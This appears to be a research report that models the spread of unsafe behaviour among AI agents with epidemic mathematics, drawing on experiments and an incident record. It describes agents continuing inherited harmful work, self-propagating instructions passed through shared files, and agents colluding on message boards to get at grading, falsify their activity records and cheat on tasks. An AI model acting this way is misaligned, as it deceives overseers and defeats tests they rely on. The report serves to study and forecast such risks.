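Here $\lambda$ is the rate at which an affected agent passes material to others, $\gamma$ is the rate at which affected agents recover or are stopped, and $q$ is the probability that a recipient adopts the behaviour. The ratio $d = \lambda/\gamma$ is the number of agents that one affected agent reaches before it stops. The mutation rate $p$ does not appear in this formula, so training that halves $p$ halves the number of first cases, but each case can spread as far as before.

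For a population that mixes several models, R is the largest eigenvalue of a table of such numbers, one for each pair of models. Suppose an affected agent on model A passes the behaviour to 0.5 agents on model A and 1.5 on model B, while one on model B passes it to 0.2 agents on model A and 0.5 on model B. The behaviour would die out in a test of either model alone. In the mixed population, R is $0.5+\sqrt{1.5\times 0.2}$, or about 1.05, so the behaviour can keep spreading.

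### How readily agents continue unsafe work

Wu and colleagues tested adoption in 20 simulated workplace scenarios. Each agent faced a scenario in three versions: a normal task, a direct request to do something harmful, and an instruction to continue another agent's unfinished harmful work. The researchers counted only harmful actions that the agent carried out.

| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
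|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Three of the models were much more likely to behave harmfully when they inherited the behaviour than when somebody asked for it. A safety test that uses only direct requests would therefore underestimate how easily the behaviour can pass between agents.

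The normal tasks do not show that first deviations are rare, because zero cases in 20 is compatible with a rate as high as 14 percent. First deviations may not have been rare in the OpenAI tests, since agents set up two separate message boards within about six hours.

Adoption also depended on how much of the unsafe work the agent inherited. The DeepSeek model's adoption rate fell from 85 percent to zero when it inherited only the first three quarters of that work. But in every one of these runs it stalled or ran out of time rather than completing the task safely, so a forecaster can't treat the absence of harm as recovery.

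The test's main limitation is that it covers only one step of the spread. The researchers wrote the unsafe work with a modified model and gave it to the agents directly, so no agent had to find it or pass it on. Wu and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a self-sustaining outbreak.

### From an adoption rate to a projection

Suppose each affected agent reaches five others, and each of those adopts the behaviour with probability 0.40, the lowest rate in the table for inherited work. Then

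$$R = 5 \times 0.40 = 2.0$$

There is a 92 percent chance ($1-0.6^5$) that at least one of the five adopts the behaviour. One case leads on average to two more, then four, then eight, and in a large well-mixed population without reinfection about 80 percent of agents would eventually be affected. This projection assumes, without evidence from the experiment, that every agent that does harm also passes the behaviour on, and that the behaviour reaches five agents that have not yet encountered it.

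Multiplying contacts by the adoption rate did work for the first step of spread in an experiment on factual errors. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) gave one of six copies of Grok 4.3 a false claim and varied how many of the others it could contact. That copy convinced an average of 0.67 agents with two contacts, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five, a third of its contacts each time. When the researchers let 12 of the 36 tasks run longer, the claim reached an average of 1.0 of the five other agents with two contacts and 1.7 with four or five. A group of six leaves almost no room for further growth, even with an R of 1.67.

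Niu and colleagues show that if an agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its contacts, adding contacts weakens each link in proportion and leaves R unchanged. A forecaster therefore has to know whether an agent with ten contacts sends twice as many messages in total as an agent with five, or the same number divided among more contacts.

### Measured spread among assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tracked the spread of unwanted, self-propagating instructions among simulated assistants connected only through the files their users exchanged. The largest runs had 30 assistants and three starting points. Each assistant affected early passed the instructions on to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, compared with a projected 2.0. By the end, the instructions had reached 60 to 100 percent of the assistants, depending on the language model and the run.

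An aggregate model would have predicted the final reach fairly well. If 10 percent of assistants start out affected, the final-size equation gives a reach of 57 percent for an R of 1.3 and 85 percent for an R of 2.1. But the model would have been wrong about the pace. The number of affected assistants grew nearly linearly, by about one every two time steps, rather than doubling each generation. R is the number of further cases each case causes, not how long they take, and here the pace was limited by how often assistants encountered the instructions. In a set of smaller runs, assistants that read an affected file adopted its instructions 69 to 100 percent of the time, but only 18 to 55 percent of the files that unaffected assistants read contained them.

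Transmission was also very uneven. Of the affected assistants, 53 percent passed nothing on, while the most active 20 percent caused 69 percent of transmissions. Every affected assistant except the first few has one source, so the average number of transmissions per assistant over a finished run must be slightly below 1, and here it was about 0.9. Some unevenness is therefore expected even if chance alone decides who passes the instructions on, in which case 41 percent would pass on nothing and the top 20 percent would cause about 53 percent of transmissions. A geometric distribution, in which each additional recipient is less likely than the last by a constant factor, gives 53 and 67 percent, much closer to the observed figures.

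However, assistants affected late in a run had little time left and few unaffected colleagues to reach. These totals could therefore overstate the unevenness at the start of an outbreak, when it matters most for a forecast.

### One average, many outbreak risks

Let $p_n$ be the probability that an affected agent passes the behaviour to $n$ others, and let $z$ be the probability that a chain starting with one agent dies out. The chain dies out only if the chains from all its recipients do, so

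$$z = \sum_n p_n z^n$$

If one agent in five passes the behaviour to ten others and the rest pass it to nobody, R is 2.0 and the equation becomes $z = 0.8 + 0.2z^{10}$. The solution is 0.83, so the chance of a large outbreak is 17 percent. The table gives this chance for other patterns with the same average in a large population.

| Pattern of transmission, R = 2.0 | First agent passes nothing on | Large outbreak |
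|---|---|---|
| Five contacts, each adopting independently with probability 0.40 | 8% | 89% |
| Random number of recipients, with equal chances for every agent | 14% | 80% |
| Geometric distribution | 33% | 50% |
| All agents adopt the same 40% of behaviours and reject the rest | 60% | 40% |
| One agent in five passes it to ten others, the rest to nobody | 80% | 17% |

When all agents adopt the same behaviours, testing one agent beforehand removes the uncertainty, as it did with the wording of the false claim. When a few agents do most of the spreading, the forecaster needs to know where the behaviour starts. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose files others read most in its run, so records of who reads whose files could help identify such agents in advance.

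The risk of a large outbreak accumulates across first cases, even when the risk from each one is low. With the geometric pattern, ten independent first cases have a 99.9 percent chance of producing at least one large outbreak. The mutation rate therefore strongly affects the risk over a month of operation, even though it has no effect on R.

The threshold is even less sharp in small groups. Niu and colleagues simulated networks of 32 agents 500 times per setting and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents were affected. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6 percent of runs with an R of 0.64 and in only 19.6 percent with an R of 1.20. When they varied only the number of contacts, keeping R at 1.20 and each agent's total communication fixed, the share ranged from 16 to 28 percent. Predicting an outbreak whenever R was above 1 would have been wrong in most of the runs with an R of 1.20.

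### Strategies change as they spread

Agents reword what they pass on and sometimes lose part of it, whereas an epidemic model treats everyone as catching roughly the same thing. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an average of 98 percent of assistants running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took on the unwanted goal in the smaller runs, but only 71 percent kept enough of the instructions to spread it further. A count of misbehaving agents would overstate how many can pass the behaviour on.

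Agents can also improve a strategy. Those on the OpenAI message board found ways to falsify parts of their own activity records and improved these methods over three days. At least three agents seem to have succeeded before the first widely adopted version appeared. METR does not know why the earlier versions failed to spread, but suggests that their inventors had not shared easy-to-use instructions. About 7 percent of the agents in METR's records used some version, whereas more than 90 percent of active agents joined the attack. The two behaviours spread so differently through the same population, on the same board, that no single R describes both.

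### Agents choose their contacts

In the standard epidemic equations, the contact rate is constant. People who fear infection lower it by staying at home, but agents on the board sought each other out because the messages were useful. Some agents were assigned to recruit others that had little computing budget left and so had less to lose from a risky experiment. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

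The jump from 20 to over 90 percent participation shows how quickly such rates can change. It followed a report of success that everyone on the board could read. Fitting a curve to the rates from earlier days would not have predicted it. Measuring a single agent's response might have, but only if the forecaster had thought to show the agent a board that reported a success.

A message or file can also keep affecting agents after its author has stopped. One file in the simulations directly affected 14 assistants over 41 time steps and, through them and others, led to 22 of the run's 30 cases. After the period METR investigated, a later group of agents found the OpenAI board again and adopted a convention the first group had invented. Resetting every affected agent would not have ended that outbreak. Epidemiologists face a similar problem with cholera, so they add the contaminated water to their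 equations as a separate variable. A model of agents would have to track affected files as well as affected agents.

### When a shared cause looks like contagion

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal OpenAI model, and the test designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks could not be solved in the intended way. The agent that founded the main board had worked for more than seven hours when it concluded that its task was impossible and asked for help. If thousands of copies reach that conclusion after different lengths of time and then start to cheat, the total number of agents that have cheated follows an S-shaped curve even if no agent ever contacts another, so the shape of the curve is not evidence of contagion.

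One agent created a personal mailbox on the board on 9 July, but nobody used it. Another agent apparently invented the same thing independently about five hours later. The first clear case of copying in METR's records came roughly eight hours after that, when an agent inspected another agent's mailbox and set up its own.

METR also had AI systems classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By these labels, 97 were seeking information about the grading or access to it, 25 had received an assignment from another agent, and 21 were trying to help their peers. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully. If they are roughly right, nearly all the agents already had a reason to join, and could act on it through the board. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out, but such refusals were rare.

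The distinction affects which intervention to choose. Cutting off communication stops contagion but leaves the shared cause in place, while removing the impossible tasks eliminates that cause but still allows contagion. To measure each effect, a researcher could run the same agents on the same tasks with and without communication. If 5 percent of the isolated agents and 60 percent of the connected ones misbehaved, communication would account for 55 percentage points. Repeating both runs without the impossible tasks would show how much of the remaining misbehaviour those tasks cause. Researchers cannot currently do this with the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.
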